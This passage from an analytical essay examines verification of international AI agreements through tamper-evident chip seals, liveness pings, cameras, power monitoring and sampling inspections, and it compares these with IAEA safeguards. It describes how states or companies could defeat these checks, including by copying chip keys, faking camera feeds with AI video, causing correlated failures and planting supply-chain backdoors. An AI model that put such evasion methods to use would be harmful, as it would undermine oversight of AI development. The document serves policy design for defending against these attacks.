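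Between visits, the verifier could send each chip a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which a chip that someone has taken apart couldn't answer. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this a liveness ping in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They caution that AI chips often need maintenance or fail, so a missing answer is not reliable evidence of tampering. An unusually large number of missing answers would be better evidence, and an owner that tampers with 5,000 chips may find it hard to keep the number normal. But if the owner has copied the chips' keys, other devices can answer in their place.

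Cameras could record people opening racks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend giving each camera a cryptographic identity and placing it in view of another camera, which would record anyone who interferes with it. They consider AI-generated video a significant threat because it could replace a live feed. The cameras also need protection from tampering. Johnston and colleagues found the tamper detection in many security and monitoring devices "absent or remarkably unsophisticated", and judged a wide variety of surveillance hardware highly vulnerable to deception.

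Some checks don't involve opening anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing a data centre's power consumption with what its declared chips should use. This could expose undeclared chips, but it would not show that somebody had altered a declared one. The same work rates checking chips for tampering as "Easy if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with", which is true, but making such chips is the hardest part.

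Finally, a large operation involves many people, any of whom might report it. If each participant independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent for a team of 10 and about 63 percent for a team of 100. These numbers are more realistic for a company than for a government, whose staff may believe in what they are doing or fear the consequences of speaking. Their decisions are also not independent, because one arrest can deter everyone else from reporting.

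### When protections fail together

Petrie and Aarne recommend combining protections, which is a sensible response to weak seals. How much this helps depends on whether one act can disable several of the protections.

Suppose a seal, a camera and a liveness ping would each miss a certain operation 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.1 percent of the time. Now add a 5 percent chance that the owner has some way of disabling all three at once. The chance that all three miss the operation rises to about 5.1 percent. A fourth protection with the same weakness would lower it only to 5.0 percent.

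A prover can cause such a joint failure in several ways. It may run the network that carries both the camera feed and the pings. The same maintenance crew may have access to the seals and the cameras. The inspectors may rely on a single reading device or a single database of serial numbers, and one bribed inspector can vouch for all the evidence. Where seals and cameras protect each other, defeating one can also leave the other exposed.

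The protections need different operators and equipment to be independent, and should detect different physical effects. A laboratory in the verifier's own country and a power meter outside the data centre have little in common with a seal on a rack, so a trick that defeats the seal is unlikely to affect them. Petrie and Aarne apply the same principle to the monitoring processor. They suggest buying three processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them, and following the majority if their results differ.

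### How many chips the cheater needs

The scale argument holds only for violations that require many tampered chips. The next table keeps the fleet of 100,000 and the sample of 500, and assumes a p of 0.9, which is generous to the inspectors. The middle two chip counts are illustrative.

| Aim | Tampered chips | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a signing key or an AI model | 1 | 0.4% |
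| Run a small secret project | 50 | 20% |
| Go far beyond a limit on training | 5,000 | above 99.9% |
| Leave the agreement openly | all | certain, but too late to prevent use |

Harack and colleagues draw the same distinction. They think random inspection could significantly constrain a scheme that requires physical changes to a broad range of hardware. But they think inspection after the fact cannot guard against a single altered device that could get inside a trusted group of chips and read large amounts of sensitive data, so that threat calls for a tamper-responsive enclosure.

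The kind of adversary matters as much as the number of chips. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states.

Ansari judges that a company would mostly attack software and firmware because that is cheaper than physical tampering. If it did tamper with hardware, it would need many employees to keep quiet about a crime. Sampling suits this case well. A regulator may not need to be nearly certain of catching tampering, since even a 20 percent chance of prosecution could deter executives who would gain only a commercial advantage.

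Non-state groups can carry out selective physical attacks with equipment they can buy. Few of them own thousands of accelerators, so they are more likely to want a key or a model from someone else's chips. Random inspection would do almost nothing to stop them. However, the chips' owner would also want to stop them, and can guard the equipment every day, which a visiting inspector can't.

A state that cheats covertly is the hardest case for seals. It can practise for months against the exact inspection procedure, and its technicians are following orders, so p may well be zero. Shavit points out that a government could also have several companies each contribute a few chips to one training run, which would keep the tampered share of any one fleet small. Inspectors can counter this by treating all the fleets as one, but that takes many more inspections. Rival governments would also want more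 certainty than a regulator would, because they might lose a military advantage if a violation were missed.

If a state is willing to cheat openly, the sampling calculation no longer matters. It can cut every seal on the first day.

Ansari concludes that protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and detectable for states. Petrie and Aarne likewise want getting around the system not to be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. This standard is reasonable for companies, but it leaves the main difficulty with states unsolved, because a skilled state that can remove or imitate the evidence a seal provides can tamper without being detected.

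### Tampering before the seal goes on

A seal can show only what has happened since someone applied it. If a chip leaves the factory with a backdoor, the owner can exploit it years later without touching the seal, and inspectors will find the seal intact.

Scale favours the attacker in this kind of attack. Ansari regards it as the more serious threat from states, because a change to the design or the manufacturing process can spread to an entire production run. Every chip the inspectors sample may then contain the backdoor, but recognising it is very hard. A weakness that a state planted in the design of the enclosure would spread in the same way.

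Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state that took dozens of chips apart and found no backdoor could still be using others that have one.

One proposed remedy is for rival states to jointly monitor the chip's design and manufacture, but chipmakers and their governments would resist revealing trade secrets. Another is to use simpler chips for verification, which examiners can image reliably, and leave the advanced accelerator outside the trusted part of the system. Simpler chips are slower, so they may struggle to keep up with what they are monitoring. Shavit recommends open designs for the security components, so that anyone can check them for backdoors, but does not attempt a full solution to supply-chain attacks. An open design also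 doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Ansari's comparison with the IAEA has some merit. Advanced chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses and come from concentrated supply chains, and inspectors can count both. The agency's experience also shows that states will accept seals and inspections at sensitive sites when they see a benefit.

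But if the agency doubts a seal, it can measure the uranium again. A verifier that doubts a seal on an accelerator can count the chips again, but this won't show what they computed in the past six months. If the seal was protecting the only trustworthy record of that work, the information is gone. The nearest equivalent to measuring the uranium again would be checking independent records, such as logs that the chips had already sent to a server outside the owner's control.

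Ansari lists other differences. Chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't find them. A trained model can be copied, and the copies don't need the chips that produced it. The nuclear system also took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is changing much faster. A single large fleet could also have several times as many chips as the 27,900 seals the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. Checking only a sample of the seals, or sealing more chips in each enclosure, could make this manageable.

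The agency's history also shows the risk of undeclared equipment. In the 1980s it concentrated its inspections on known facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, as Avellar and Grunewald note. It later began to combine inspections with a broad range of other information about each state.

A random sample of declared chips also misses undeclared chips, which would have no seals. Shavit's proposal therefore includes an international directory that records the owner of each chip from the factory onward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty with commentary, says that data centres with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, but it still describes a secret project using undeclared chips as a significant challenge.
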